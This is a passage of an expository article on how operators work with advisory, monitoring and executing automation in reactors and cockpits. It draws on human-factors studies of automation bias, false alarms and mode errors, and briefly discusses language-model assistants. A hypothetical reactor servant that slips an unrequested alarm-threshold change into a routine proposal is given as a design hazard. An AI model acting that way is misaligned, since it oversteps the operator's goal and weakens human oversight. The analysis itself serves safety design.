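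An operator can check the consultant's answer by solving the problem independently and comparing the results. Woods notes that this makes the person and the machine redundant, like two pumps installed to do the same job. It also uses much of the time the consultant might have saved, and it requires the operator to stay good at diagnosis, which is difficult if the machine does most of it. Woods had met developers of commercial systems who were reluctant to provide good explanations. Some feared that a series of explanations would help competitors copy the product. Others feared that customers' staff would learn enough from the explanations to leave and start competing businesses.

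Woods proposes instead treating the person and the machine as one "joint cognitive system" and judging the design by how well they perform together. The aim is for the pair to do better than either could alone, which may not happen even if the machine is usually correct. Woods assumes that each knows things the other doesn't, so the person is seldom the incompetent user that a stand-alone machine expert presupposes.

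In the approach that Woods criticises, a consultant is called in to solve a problem that is beyond the person who has it. In a joint system, the consultant is more like a member of staff who supplies information to the operator, who remains in charge of solving the problem. The consultant might criticise the operator's plan, or answer questions about side effects and what would happen if the operator tried something. In the reactor, the operator might propose cutting the feed, and the consultant might reply that the next unit will run short in four minutes. The operator could then adjust the plan instead of accepting or rejecting someone else's.

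Woods's argument is about a hypothetical consultant, and the article does not settle how closely real ones resemble it. According to the article, an experiment should measure how well the person and the machine perform together.

### Technicians and reactor operators

Roth, Bennett and Woods (1987), in *Human Interaction with an Intelligent Machine*, studied technicians who used an expert system to find faults in electro-mechanical equipment. The main result, as Knee and Schryver summarise it, was that the technicians and the system together performed worse when the technicians were passive, supplying information to the system or following its directions. The technicians were still needed to cope with situations the system's designers had not anticipated, and their passivity generally prevented them from doing so.

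Roth notes the irony that designers often justify automation by pointing to human incompetence, then depend on the same people to help the machine when it meets something outside its design range. The result supports Woods's objection, though Woods was one of the researchers. It also suggests that a designer can weaken a diagnostic program by giving its users too little to do, even if its rules stay the same.

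Nuclear operators also work under time pressure. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission sponsored two experiments on an aid for them at the Idaho National Engineering Laboratory. *Experimental evaluation of an expert system for nuclear reactor operators* describes the aid, the Response Tree System, which assesses the state of a reactor system after an accident and recommends corrective actions. Operators used it through colour displays and a touch panel.

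*Response tree evaluation* reports the first experiment, from 1983. The aid was meant to help operators line up a piping system when components or supporting systems had failed. Twenty-eight reactor operators had to line up a system to inject coolant and stop a temperature rise in a simulated reactor. They did no better with the aid than without it.

The laboratory then improved the aid and ran a second controlled experiment with trained reactor operators. The report on that experiment, also titled *Response tree evaluation*, calls the new version the automated response tree system and compares the two experiments. The failure to find a benefit in 1983 therefore applies to an early version of one aid, used for one kind of task.

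An experiment at the Halden man-machine laboratory in Norway had a better outcome. *Effects of Using a Diagnostic Rule-Based Expert System* describes a test of DISKET, a program from the Japan Atomic Energy Research Institute, on a full simulator of a pressurised water reactor. Operators who used DISKET made better diagnoses and reached them more directly. The results may differ from Idaho's because DISKET helped operators find out what was wrong, while the response tree helped them arrange a remedy, but the experiments differed in too many other ways to be sure.

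A program that leads the operator directly to a solution helps if the solution is right. Operators sometimes settle on one explanation too early and stop considering others, and Woods was concerned that a program offering a wrong solution could make this worse.

Another simulator study, *A laboratory evaluation of a human operator support system*, gives two further reasons why an aid might do harm. Operators may have too little to think about if they only follow its advice. They may also have too much to think about, because the aid is another system to understand and check. Giving operators more checking to do might therefore solve the first problem but cause the second.

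### Thirty pilots and four storms

Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, looked more closely at how a recommendation affects the person who receives it. They asked 30 airline pilots to replan flights that had run into bad weather. Each pilot used one of three versions of a planning program, with ten pilots to a version:

- In the sketching version, the pilot drew a route on a map and the computer worked out its fuel use, arrival time and best altitudes.
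- In the on-request version, the pilot could also set limits on turbulence and rain, and ask the computer for the shortest route within them.
- In the automatic version, the computer proposed a route as soon as it detected a problem, and the pilot could still use the other tools.

The on-request version is a consultant that recommends solutions. The sketching version is closer to Woods's idea of a consultant, because it shows pilots the consequences of their own plans. The automatic version gives advice without being asked, so it behaves like a monitor. None of the three versions could change the aircraft's course.

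In the first case, a line of thunderstorms blocked the way from the Portland area to the Chicago area, and all 30 pilots went north of it. Of the 20 whose computer could recommend a route, 18 took its recommendation. Two of the ten sketchers chose that route, and six flew farther from the storm. Four sketchers worked out routes both north and south of the storm in detail, which none of the other 20 pilots did.

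All the routes were reasonable, but the sketchers were more cautious, and Layton and colleagues traced this to what the pilots had to look at. Sketchers had to build the route one leg at a time, and at one point they had to decide whether to turn towards the destination or stay north a little longer. The close-up view showed that the direct leg passed near the storm's forecast position, so pilots wondered what would happen if the forecast was wrong. Most of the others looked at the whole route on a national map, saw that it cleared the storm and accepted it. Layton and colleagues think that calling this "overreliance" explains very little, and they admit that they had not predicted it.

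The second case shows how a recommendation can help. Pilots could plausibly route around a storm to the north or south, but the southern route had strong headwinds. Four of the ten sketchers went south, which used about 3% more fuel and took about eight minutes longer. Three of the sketchers had not looked at the map of winds. Of the 20 pilots whose computer could suggest routes, 19 went north.

For the third case, the researchers chose weather that would make the computer give poor advice. On a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio, the program recommended an eastern route between two severe thunderstorms that might grow and merge, because it treated forecasts as certain. One sketcher chose that route, as did three pilots with the on-request version and four with the automatic version.

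Those numbers differ in the expected direction but are small. With ten pilots in each group, differences of that size would arise by chance roughly three times in ten. The pilots' reasoning is more informative. Nine of the ten with the automatic version worked out more than one kind of route in detail, compared with five of the sketchers and three of the on-request group, so they were not simply accepting what the computer told them. Several worked out a western route, saw moderate turbulence at some altitudes near the end of it, and rejected it for that reason alone. They then went back to the computer's route without examining it as severely. One of them said afterwards that the western route was better.

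Having to sketch a route did not guarantee a good decision. The sketcher who took the eastern route chose it one point at a time, without comparing the whole route with a western one. Another went around the storm to the east and used 24% more fuel than a reasonable western route would have needed. In the fourth case, which had fewer plausible routes, the three versions made little clear difference.

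These results complicate the idea that advice is safer if the operator has to ask for it. In the first case, the on-request and automatic groups were equally likely to take the computer's route. A pilot who asks almost immediately gets the recommendation before thinking much about the problem, just as if it had come unasked. Having pilots make their own plan before seeing the computer's might help. The experiment did not test this directly, but the sketchers' attention to the uncertain forecast is a reason to try it.

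### Language models as consultants

None of these experiments involved a language model, but an operator who consults one goes through the same six steps. Framing the question becomes easier because the operator can use ordinary words and ask follow-up questions. This suits the "what would happen if" questions that Woods wanted consultants to answer, if the model has a reliable way to predict how the plant behaves. As with older systems, the operator avoids the two minutes of typing only if engineers have connected the model to live data.

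Operators may find it harder to judge a language model's answers than those of Chevron's OPAS, which told them when it had found no match for the readings. A language model can produce a fluent answer about a fault that neither its training nor its reference documents cover, and the operator may be unable to tell from the wording that anything is missing. Besides counting correct answers, a test of such an assistant should therefore compare operators working in a simulator with and without it, include faults that it gets wrong, and record how many of the wrong answers the operators catch and how much time they have left.

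### Whether an aid is safe because it cannot act

The usual argument for an advisory aid in a dangerous plant is that the operator remains in charge. *A Computuerized Operator Support System Prototype* proposes a system to help nuclear operators with urgent faults, and argues that advisory systems in other industries have improved operators' performance while still letting them make the final decisions independently.

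A consultant can't open a valve itself, so a faulty rule affects the plant only if a person acts on the resulting advice. This gives the person a chance to stop the mistake. An agent with the same faulty rule would not provide that chance.

The protection this gives depends on how many of the mistakes the person catches. The IAEA report says that nobody had yet fully developed a reliable method for verifying expert systems, and that operators were expected to remain the main decision makers for the foreseeable future. If designers cannot be sure that the advice is right, the safety case depends heavily on the operator's judgment. But in the third case, seven of the 20 pilots whose computer could recommend a route chose the poor one, although they were experienced professionals with other routes available and no emergency on board. Experiments on automation bias have studied the same weakness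 in people who work with warning systems.

The operator is least able to check the consultant's advice when both rely on the same evidence. If the reactor's thermometer has drifted, an on-line consultant and an operator who reads the same thermometer will probably reach the same wrong conclusion. An operator who can check a second thermometer is more likely to catch the mistake.

Advice can also do harm without being wrong. A correct answer that arrives after nine minutes is little help to the reactor operator, who might have found it sooner alone. An incomplete answer can be nearly as bad. Woods quotes a description of engineers who let a program lay out an integrated circuit and get it back with five wires unconnected. They don't know why the program put anything where it did, so they have to think through the whole problem again.

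An aid that cannot act cannot cause an accident by acting, but this does not show that operators are safer with it than without it. For a consultant, safety also depends on whether operators ask for advice. An operator who has not noticed that the reactor is warming has no reason to ask, so even an excellent consultant will give no advice before the relief valve opens.

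## The monitor: watching and warning unasked

A monitor reads live data, compares them with a limit or a model, and warns the operator without being asked if the difference is large enough. The operator then decides how to respond. A monitor is useful when, for example, the operator has not noticed that a reactor is warming. But it can also interrupt when nothing is wrong, and operators who hear many false warnings become slower to respond to real ones.

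Most monitors watch the process. Others, called critics, watch what the operator does and comment on it.

### From live data to a warning

The simplest monitor compares a reading with a fixed limit. Suppose the designer of the overheating reactor sets a warning at 184 °C. The warning sounds two minutes after the reactor passes 180 °C and eight minutes before the relief valve opens. An operator who then turns to the off-line consultant needs another six minutes, so the extra cooling starts at 196 °C, two minutes before the valve opens.

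A fixed limit does not account for what else is happening in the plant. A temperature of 184 °C might be normal at one stage of production and alarming at another. A reactor that climbs from 150 °C to 183 °C in ten minutes is probably in trouble, even though it has not reached the limit. More elaborate monitors therefore look for patterns across several readings.

Hajek, Miller and colleagues (1988), in *A Generic Task Approach to a Real Time Nuclear Power Plant Fault*, describe a design from Ohio State University in which one program continually checks plant readings against preset limits. When a reading crosses a limit, the program either calls up the matching emergency procedure or starts a second program to find the cause. The second program tests broad classes of fault first and looks further only into those that fit.

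In one example, the water level in the reactor vessel falls because a recirculation valve has opened by mistake, and the flow sensor on that line has also failed. The program rules out a major loss of coolant, partly because the pressure around the vessel has not risen. It concludes that the valve is open, flags the sensor as doubtful, substitutes the expected flow and repeats the diagnosis. The team developed the system with data from a plant simulator, so the example shows how a monitor can reason about a fault but not whether it helps an operator.

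Detecting a change and deciding whether to mention it are separate problems. *Managing Abnormal Situations II* describes AEGIS, a design for refineries that would condense thousands of readings into the smallest set of "situations" that explained them, each with an estimate of certainty. AEGIS might report that the liquid level in a distillation tower was too high for a certain operation, but only if the operators were planning that operation. The monitor therefore has to know the operators' plans as well as the state of the plant.

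### Hits, misses and false alarms

Each time a monitor checks the process, there are four possible outcomes:

| | Fault present | No fault |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor warns | Hit | False alarm |
| Monitor stays silent | Miss | Correct rejection |

The hit rate is the share of faults that set off a warning, and the false-alarm rate is the share of fault-free checks that set one off. Both rates describe the detector, but an operator who hears an alarm needs to know how likely it is to be real. Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, calls this the positive predictive value. It depends on the hit rate, the false-alarm rate and the base rate (how common faults are).

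Suppose there is one fault in every 1,000 checks, and the monitor has a 99% hit rate and a 1% false-alarm rate. In 100,000 checks, the counts would be as follows:

| | Fault present | No fault | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor warns | 99 | 999 | 1,098 |
| Monitor stays silent | 1 | 98,901 | 98,902 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only 99 of the 1,098 alarms are real, or about 9%. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same answer:

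P(fault given alarm) = (0.99 × 0.001) / (0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.999) ≈ 0.09

The alarm is still informative, because it raises the chance of a fault from 0.1% to 9%. Silence is more reliable than an alarm, since a fault is present in only about one in 99,000 silences.

People find this calculation much easier with counts than with percentages. Schuler describes a 1998 experiment by Hoffrage and Gigerenzer in which 48 doctors worked out what a positive test result meant for their patient. They were right in 10% of cases when given probabilities and in 46% when given counts.

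The monitor in the example is an excellent detector. Signal detection theory measures sensitivity as d′, which is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate after both are converted into standard deviations on a normal curve. A d′ of 0 is no better than guessing, and Schuler describes 5 as near perfect. This monitor's d′ is about 4.65. Most of its alarms are still false because faults are so rare. For half of them to be real at the same hit rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1%. This calculation is the same whether engineers write the detector's rules by hand or a machine-learning program derives them from past data.

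A designer who can't improve the detector can still move its threshold. If the designer lowers it until the monitor catches 99.9% of faults, the false-alarm rate rises to about 5.9% at the same sensitivity. In 100,000 checks the monitor catches roughly one more fault and gives about 4,900 more false alarms, and only about 2% of its alarms are now real. At one check a minute, the operator would hear more than 40 false alarms in a 12-hour shift instead of 7. (This treats the checks as independent. In practice, a drifting thermometer would probably produce a run of false alarms.)

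If a missed fault could wreck the reactor and a false alarm takes a minute to check, the lower threshold may still be better, but only if the operator responds to the fortieth false alarm as carefully as to the first.

### How operators respond to false alarms

Researchers divide an operator's dependence on a monitor into compliance, which is acting when the monitor warns, and reliance, which is carrying on with other work when it is silent. One would expect false alarms to reduce compliance and misses to reduce reliance.

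Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this with 32 students. Each student used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a gauge for values outside a safe range. The researchers had deliberately made the gauge hard to read. One group had no help and another had a perfect alarm. The third group's alarm caught every failure but also gave 32 false alarms in 80 trials. The fourth group's alarm gave no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures. The last two alarms were each right 60% of the time.

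Students with no alarm took 0.82 seconds on average to respond to a failure. Those whose alarm missed failures took 0.88 seconds, and those whose alarm gave false warnings took 1.91 seconds. The false alarms also made them worse at telling failures from normal readings than students with no alarm. When a real alarm sounded, they usually agreed with it, but apparently only after checking the gauge.

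The false alarms also reduced reliance. These students could have ignored the gauge while the alarm was silent, because it never missed a failure. But they followed the target less accurately during silent periods than the students with the perfect alarm, which suggests that they kept looking at the gauge. Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are so noticeable that people come to regard the whole system as unreliable, without distinguishing between false alarms and misses.

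This does not settle whether false alarms or misses are worse. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, Wickens and Colcombe (2007) had student pilots follow a target while watching for conflicts with other aircraft. According to Schuler's summary, the pilots did better with an alarm that gave four false alarms for every miss than with one that produced equal numbers of both. One possible explanation is that Dixon's gauge took effort to read, which made each false alarm harder to check.

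Other experiments suggest that people are much less likely to ignore alarms they can check. Schuler describes four by Manzey and colleagues (2014), in which participants ran a simulated chemical plant while doing a second task. The share of alarms that were real ranged from 10% to 90%. When participants had no way to check an alarm, many of those whose alarms were mostly false ignored nearly all of them. When they could check, they ignored far fewer, even if checking took extra effort. But they began ignoring alarms again when the researchers made the second task harder.

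Schuler also pooled 22 studies of people who worked with an imperfect detector while doing another task. People more often followed alarms without checking them when more of the alarms were real, and they checked more when the detector performed badly. This is sensible, but it means that a designer who lowers the threshold also changes how the operator responds. In the reactor, a second thermometer beside the alarm display might improve compliance more than a slightly better detector would, if the operator has time to look at it.

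### How reliable a monitor has to be

Wickens and Dixon (2007) tried to find how reliable a diagnostic aid must be to help. Schuler reports that they collected 35 results from 20 studies and compared people who used an aid with people who did the same task by hand. Performance fell as reliability fell, and reliability accounted for 41% of the variation. Below about 70% reliability, people did worse with the aid than without it. Wickens and Colcombe put the threshold at around 75% and warn that people may keep depending on an aid that falls below it.

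The 70% figure is easy to misuse because reliability here means the share of all the aid's judgments that are correct. The monitor in the base-rate example is 99% reliable, although 91% of its alarms are false. A monitor that never sounded would be right 99.9% of the time. Faults are rare in that example, whereas the gauge in Dixon's experiment failed in half of the trials. A plant where faults are rare needs separate figures for the share of faults that the monitor catches and the share of its alarms that are real.

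People also make poor use of accurate monitors. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, participants had an aid with a d′ of 3 that displayed a certainty level for each judgment. The researchers tested several models of how people could combine two sources of information, and participants did little better than the least efficient ones predicted. They also combined their judgment with the aid's less efficiently than pairs of people combined theirs.

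### When operators stop looking

When a monitor is nearly always right, the operator may stop watching the process, which researchers call complacency. The operator may then miss a fault that the monitor has also missed.

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people do a flight simulation in four half-hour sessions. The participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored for malfunctions, some of which it missed. The system's reliability stayed constant, either high or low, for some participants and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants with constant reliability were substantially worse than the others at catching the malfunctions the system missed.

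The effect disappeared when monitoring was the participants' only task. They then caught the failures very efficiently, whatever the system's reliability. "Complacency" may therefore be a misleading name for what happens when busy people are attending to other tasks. Alberdi and colleagues (2009) make a similar objection to the term "over-reliance". They argue that it implies a fault in the user, and so encourages managers to respond with training or new procedures when other causes need attention.

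Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) measured both forms of automation bias, which are missing events that an aid fails to report and following its wrong advice. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, gives details of what appears to be the same experiment. Eighty students flew a simple simulation with 100 events that required a response, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half of them had a monitor that announced events and told them which button to press. The monitor failed to announce six events and gave wrong instructions for six more. The students knew that it could fail and that their other instruments were always right.

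| | With the monitor | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Missed, of the 6 events it did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | 3.92 | Not applicable |
| Correct responses to the other 88 events | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) treated these results as a reason for alarm about modern cockpits. The students with the monitor did miss far more of the unannounced events, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six wrong instructions. But they also did better overall, with about eleven more correct responses on the events the monitor handled properly and about six fewer on the twelve it got wrong. The monitor would be worth having if every event mattered equally, but not if it tended to fail on the rare, dangerous events, which are also the hardest for its designer to anticipate.

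The monitor announced 94% of events, but the students who used it estimated about 81% on average, so too much faith in the machine does not fully explain the errors. Those who said that it let them offload responsibility made more errors of both kinds.

Skitka then tested several remedies on 144 students, working alone or in pairs. Adding the word "Verify" to each instruction made no difference, and neither did telling students during training that they must check. A second crew member did not help either, though that student also had multiplication problems to do. Students who learned about the two kinds of error followed fewer wrong instructions, 2.59 out of six compared with 3.84 after ordinary training. They missed just as many unannounced events, perhaps because an unannounced event, unlike a wrong instruction, gives the operator nothing to check.

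Professional pilots make these errors too. Mosier, Skitka and Heers put pilots of aircraft with electronic displays through simulated flights. Making pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect, but those who said they felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. The researchers found this link only in a later analysis, so careful pilots may simply be the ones who feel accountable. Some pilots also remembered seeing expected signs that were never there. If an operator asks a colleague whether anything else supported an alarm, the colleague may therefore sincerely but mistakenly say yes.

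### Reporting a state or commanding an action

The wording of a warning affects how much harm it does when it is wrong. A status display reports what is happening, such as "reactor overheating", while a command display gives an instruction, such as "increase cooling". The command saves the operator a step, but the operator may carry it out without thinking about the diagnosis behind it.

Sarter and Schroeder compared status displays with command displays in *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* (2001). Twenty-seven pilots each flew 20 simulated approaches on which ice built up on the aircraft. Nine had a status display, nine had a command display and nine had neither. Both displays helped when accurate, but when they were wrong, pilots using either one handled the ice worse than pilots with neither, especially with command displays and with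 unfamiliar kinds of icing. Sarter and Schroeder conclude that status displays may be the better choice in high-risk work unless designers can be sure the aid is perfectly reliable.

Suppose a reactor's thermometer has drifted and reads too high while the temperature is normal. If the monitor displays "Reactor overheating", the operator can check that against a second thermometer. The command "Increase cooling" does not show the operator what to check. A designer can include both, putting the state and the evidence for it before the command. Commands are easier to justify when people have only seconds to act, as with aircraft collision-avoidance systems.

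### Critics

A critic warns about the operator's actions. If the operator responds to the 184 °C warning by turning the cooling valve the wrong way, a critic warns at once, while a monitor of the process can warn only after the temperature starts rising faster. Hajek and colleagues included a critic function in their design, which checks whether each step of a procedure has succeeded as the operator works through it and supplies a backup for any that fails. Critics are also useful outside control rooms. In 1999, Guerlain and colleagues studied one for blood-bank work.

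In principle, a critic avoids part of the problem Skitka found. The operator must decide before the computer comments, so the computer's opinion cannot replace the operator's first look at the evidence. The pilots who sketched their own routes around storms in Layton and colleagues' experiment had a similar advantage.

Because a critic responds to the operator's actions, it can miss a failure to act. If the operator has not noticed the overheating, the critic has nothing to respond to unless its designer has also programmed it to watch for omissions. A critic also needs information about what the operator is trying to do. If it only compares each action with a written procedure, it will issue a warning whenever an experienced operator departs from the procedure for a good reason. Skilled operators seldom make serious mistakes, so the base-rate problem applies here too, and most of the warnings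 could be false alarms.

### Idaho's early-warning system

Idaho National Laboratory has tried several of these ideas with licensed reactor operators. *Operator-in-the-Loop Study for a Computerized Operator Support System (COSS)* (Ulrich, Lew and colleagues, 2017) describes a system that combines plant displays, on-screen procedures and PRO-AID, a diagnostic program developed at Argonne National Laboratory. PRO-AID uses a diagram of the pipes and instruments, and learns the normal readings from data recorded while the plant runs steadily. When the readings become inconsistent with one another, it looks for a leak, blockage or failed component that would explain them. The display then highlights the suspect parts in yellow-green.

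In one simulated fault, a small leak opened in a pipe that carries coolant out of the reactor circuit. PRO-AID detected a problem within 18 seconds. The ordinary alarms would not have sounded for 26 minutes, because no reading had yet crossed its limit. PRO-AID narrowed the fault to a stretch of pipe but could not distinguish a break from a blockage. It advised the crew to isolate the line and keep the plant running.

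In another scenario, a pump seal leaked too slowly to set off any ordinary alarm. PRO-AID detected the leak within a few seconds, and the operators, prompted by the display, diagnosed it within two minutes.

The operators found the early warnings useful, but this is weak evidence that the system improves performance. Three crews of three, all from the same plant, took part in the project, and only the 2017 crew used live diagnoses. The results are mainly the operators' comments. The researchers also put a fault into each scenario, whereas a real plant usually has none. Before installing PRO-AID, a plant's owners would need to know how often it warns when nothing is wrong, and Ulrich and colleagues say it still needs extensive testing.

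Some of the operators' comments apply to the design of any monitor. They worried that highlighting a component would draw their attention to the wrong place if the diagnosis was mistaken. For the leaking pipe, they would have preferred the display to direct them to the reduced flow, a reading they could interpret themselves. They wanted to see how PRO-AID reached its conclusions. They also wanted the warning panel to stay on the screen when there was nothing to report, so they could tell a quiet system from a missing one.

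The crew also tried a simpler version for the turbine controls, in which the researchers scripted the faults instead of connecting a full diagnostic program. In one scenario, the system acted as a critic and warned the operators about an action that did not match a procedure. In others, it replaced a reading it classified as faulty with an estimate and displayed a message saying so. This stretches the monitor's role because, although the system still can't move a valve, it changes the evidence the operator would use to check the system. Showing the original reading beside the estimate would keep that evidence available.

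The first two crews were also asked about letting the on-screen procedures carry out control actions by themselves. They liked having live plant data beside each step of a procedure, but did not want the system to act without their permission.

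## The servant: acting on the operator's orders

A servant meets the Idaho crews' condition that the computer not act without their permission. It does work that a consultant or monitor leaves to the operator, such as setting pumps and valves one at a time. But a badly worded order or a hasty approval can change the process directly.

### From an order to a cooling sequence

Miller defines delegation as giving a subordinate responsibility for a task, some authority to decide how to do it, and some resources to do it with. The subordinate must have something to decide, because a supervisor who specifies every detail saves no work.

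Suppose the monitor's warning sounds when the reactor reaches 184 °C, and the operator takes two minutes to confirm that it really is overheating. The temperature is now 188 °C, and the relief valve will open in six minutes. With a servant, the rest might go like this:

1. The operator states a goal and a limit: bring the reactor down to 175 °C, using no more than half of the cooling water it shares with the next unit.
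2. The servant turns this into detailed commands: start the second cooling pump, open the cooling valve to 60% and cut the feed by a tenth.
3. It carries out the commands in order, checking that the pump is running before it opens the valve.
4. It reports that the equipment has responded and that the temperature is levelling off at 190 °C.
5. It waits. If half the water turns out to be too little, it tells the operator and takes no more until the operator changes the limit.

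In this invented example, the order takes half a minute to enter and another half minute to carry out. An operator making the same adjustments by hand might take two minutes, by which time the reactor would be at 192 °C. The servant also leaves the operator free to look for the cause.

The operator still has to choose the goal, word the order and check the result, because the servant will carry out a bad order as readily as a good one. If the thermometer has drifted and reads too high, an operator may order cooling, and the servant will chill a reactor that is already at its normal temperature. Sheridan compared the computers that carry out a supervisor's commands to robots that are "closely-watched and frequently reprogrammed", and the operator's remaining work is largely this watching and reprogramming.

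To check the result of an order, the operator needs to know how much control effort the servant is using, as well as whether the order has succeeded. Olson (2000), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, describes a China Airlines Boeing 747 that lost power in one engine off San Francisco. The autopilot kept the wings level, as ordered, by applying more and more force to the controls as the aircraft slowed. The crew could not easily see how much force it was applying. When they disconnected it, the force they needed surprised them, and the aircraft fell 30,000 feet before they recovered. In the reactor, the servant should report the cooling valve's position along with the temperature, because a steady temperature is good news if the valve is 60% open but a warning if it is 98% open.

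### Orders and proposals

Some servants only execute orders. Others propose an action and wait for the operator to approve it, which is called management by consent. Such a proposal can look exactly like a consultant's advice, but the servant carries out the plan itself once it has permission. A proposing servant could have displayed the cooling sequence as soon as the reactor passed 184 °C, with buttons to approve or reject it.

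An operator who gives an order already has some idea of what should happen, and the main danger is that the servant will interpret the order differently. If the aid instead proposes the remedy, the operator does not have to think of one, but may approve the proposal without forming any idea of what should happen.

Management by consent is attractive where mistakes are deadly. *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* (Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, 2007) gives the example of THAAD, a US Army system for intercepting ballistic missiles. It automates much of the work of gathering and analysing information and choosing an action, but a person controls whether the action goes ahead. In a survey of 206 airline pilots, most of them strongly preferred management by consent, usually because it kept them in control. Heavy workload and time pressure made them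 more willing to let the automation act unless they stopped it.

### The same order in a different mode

The best-documented servant is the flight management system of an airliner. Pilots enter the route, altitudes and speeds, and the system flies the aircraft accordingly through the autopilot and automatic throttle. According to guidance from the Flight Safety Foundation, pilots use a control panel to give orders for the current phase of the flight, and a separate keyboard and screen for instructions that also cover later phases. On either one, the effect of a number depends on the mode, the setting that determines what kind of target the automation pursues.

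A mode error is an action that would be right in another mode but is wrong in the machine's current one. Olson gives the example of an Airbus A320 that crashed near Strasbourg in January 1992. The crew meant to set a descent angle of about three degrees, but the autopilot was in a mode that treated their entry as a descent rate of 3,300 feet per minute. At an approach speed of 145 knots, a three-degree descent loses about 770 feet per minute, so the aircraft descended roughly four times as fast as the crew intended. It hit the ground several miles short of the runway.

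The reactor's cooling controls could contain the same trap. In manual mode, typing "60" opens the cooling valve to 60%. In automatic mode, it sets a target temperature of 60 °C, so if the reactor is at 188 °C, the controller opens the valve fully to cool it.

Pilots can lose track of the mode even if they chose it correctly. The software sometimes changes modes by itself, and pilots often miss the small indicators that show the change. They may also misunderstand how the modes work, or be unable to recall in flight what they learned in training. Sarter and Woods (1993) brought together their studies of pilots and the flight management system in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*. According to Olson, most of the pilots Sarter and Woods surveyed said that the automation had surprised them.

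Operators can give an order without knowing it, and they can withdraw it only if the display makes it visible. On the approach to Nagoya, Japan, in April 1994, the copilot of an Airbus A300 accidentally selected "go around", the mode for abandoning a landing and climbing away. The pilots kept trying to land by pushing the nose down, while the autopilot adjusted the aircraft's trim to raise it. The autopilot's design at the time did not let them override it by pushing against it. The aircraft pitched up until it was nearly vertical, stalled and crashed, killing 264 people. Disconnecting the autopilot would have stopped it from counteracting the pilots' inputs, but the crew did not work out what was causing the problem.

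### Orders with something missing

People often give one another incomplete instructions, and the listener fills the gap or asks a question. Olson points out that cockpit automation usually cannot query the pilot. Its designers therefore have to guess in advance what pilots will mean.

For example, when a pilot changes the landing runway, the flight management computers on some Boeing aircraft delete the altitude limits already entered for the descent. The designers guessed that a new runway would usually mean landing in the opposite direction, which would make the old limits useless. But sometimes the change is only a sidestep to a parallel runway, and air traffic control still expects the aircraft to keep to the limits. Pilots often don't notice that the computer has deleted them.

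In 1995, an American Airlines Boeing 757 crashed near Cali, Colombia, after the crew gave its computer an incomplete order. Controllers had cleared the crew to fly directly to a navigation point called ROZO. The crew, who had just accepted an unexpected change of approach and were short of time, entered only "R". The computer used "R" for a different beacon, near Bogotá, nearly 100 miles away in the opposite direction from the landing. It turned the aircraft towards that beacon while they were descending among mountains. The crew took almost a minute to realise that they were off course, and the aircraft hit a mountain.

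A human navigator would probably have asked why they were turning away from the airport. A computer that cannot judge whether an order is sensible can still show how it has interpreted the order. For example, it could draw the new course on a map and wait for the pilot to confirm it before turning. The reactor's servant could respond to "cool the reactor" by displaying the target temperature and how much water it is about to use. This step takes a few seconds and helps only if the operator looks at the display.

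Some mistakes stay hidden for much longer. Pilots enter much of the route before the aircraft leaves the gate, so a wrong entry may have no effect until hours into the flight, when nobody is thinking about it.

### Approval without checking

Management by consent is supposed to catch mistakes before they matter. In *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, Olson and Sarter (2001) tested whether it does. They asked 30 Boeing 757 pilots to fly eight simulated descents while responding to instructions from air traffic control. Each descent contained a conflict that should have led the pilot to refuse the proposed action or intervene. The study was partly meant to anticipate data links, which would let controllers' computers send instructions directly to the aircraft's computers.

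Olson and Sarter (1999), in *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems*, distinguish conflicts over goals from conflicts over implementation. In a goal conflict, the instruction itself is wrong. It may break another restriction on the flight or be impossible to follow, as with an instruction to descend to an altitude above the aircraft. In an implementation conflict, the instruction is sound but the automation carries it out badly. It may do less or more than the pilot expects, or do the job in an undesirable way.

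Pilots often missed the conflicts, especially under time pressure. They were particularly poor at catching implementation conflicts, and most likely to miss them when the automation did more than they expected, such as deleting the altitude limits.

Olson attributes this to how pilots monitor. In a highly automated cockpit, they no longer scan all the instruments regularly, but check that the ones that should change do so as expected. If the automation does too little, the expected change is missing from a place where the pilot is looking. If it does something extra, the evidence may be somewhere the pilot has no reason to look. In one simulator study, nearly a quarter of the pilots who did open the screen they needed still missed the error, because the screen was crowded with similar numbers.

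Trust also affected how many conflicts pilots caught. In *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, Olson (1999) found that high trust in air traffic control contributed to poor detection. Low trust in the automation did too, which is surprising because wary pilots would seem more likely to check. This suggests that telling operators to be suspicious of a servant may not be enough.

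The experiments probably don't exaggerate the problem, because every descent contained a conflict, whereas nearly all the proposals that pilots approve on real flights are harmless. A good record can make an aid's errors more harmful. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo describe an experiment by Rovira and colleagues in which participants chose targets on a simulated battlefield with an aid that was right either 80% or 60% of the time. Wrong recommendations made their choices much less accurate, and the effect was stronger with the more reliable aid.

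Suppose the reactor's servant proposes its usual cooling sequence but adds a step that raises the overheating alarm's threshold from 184 °C to 195 °C, to stop it sounding while the reactor cools. The operator expects a pump, a valve and a feed adjustment, finds all three and presses "approve" without noticing the new alarm threshold. A designer could make this mistake less likely by having the servant list separately any changes that go beyond the operator's goal.

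### An assistant for satellite controllers

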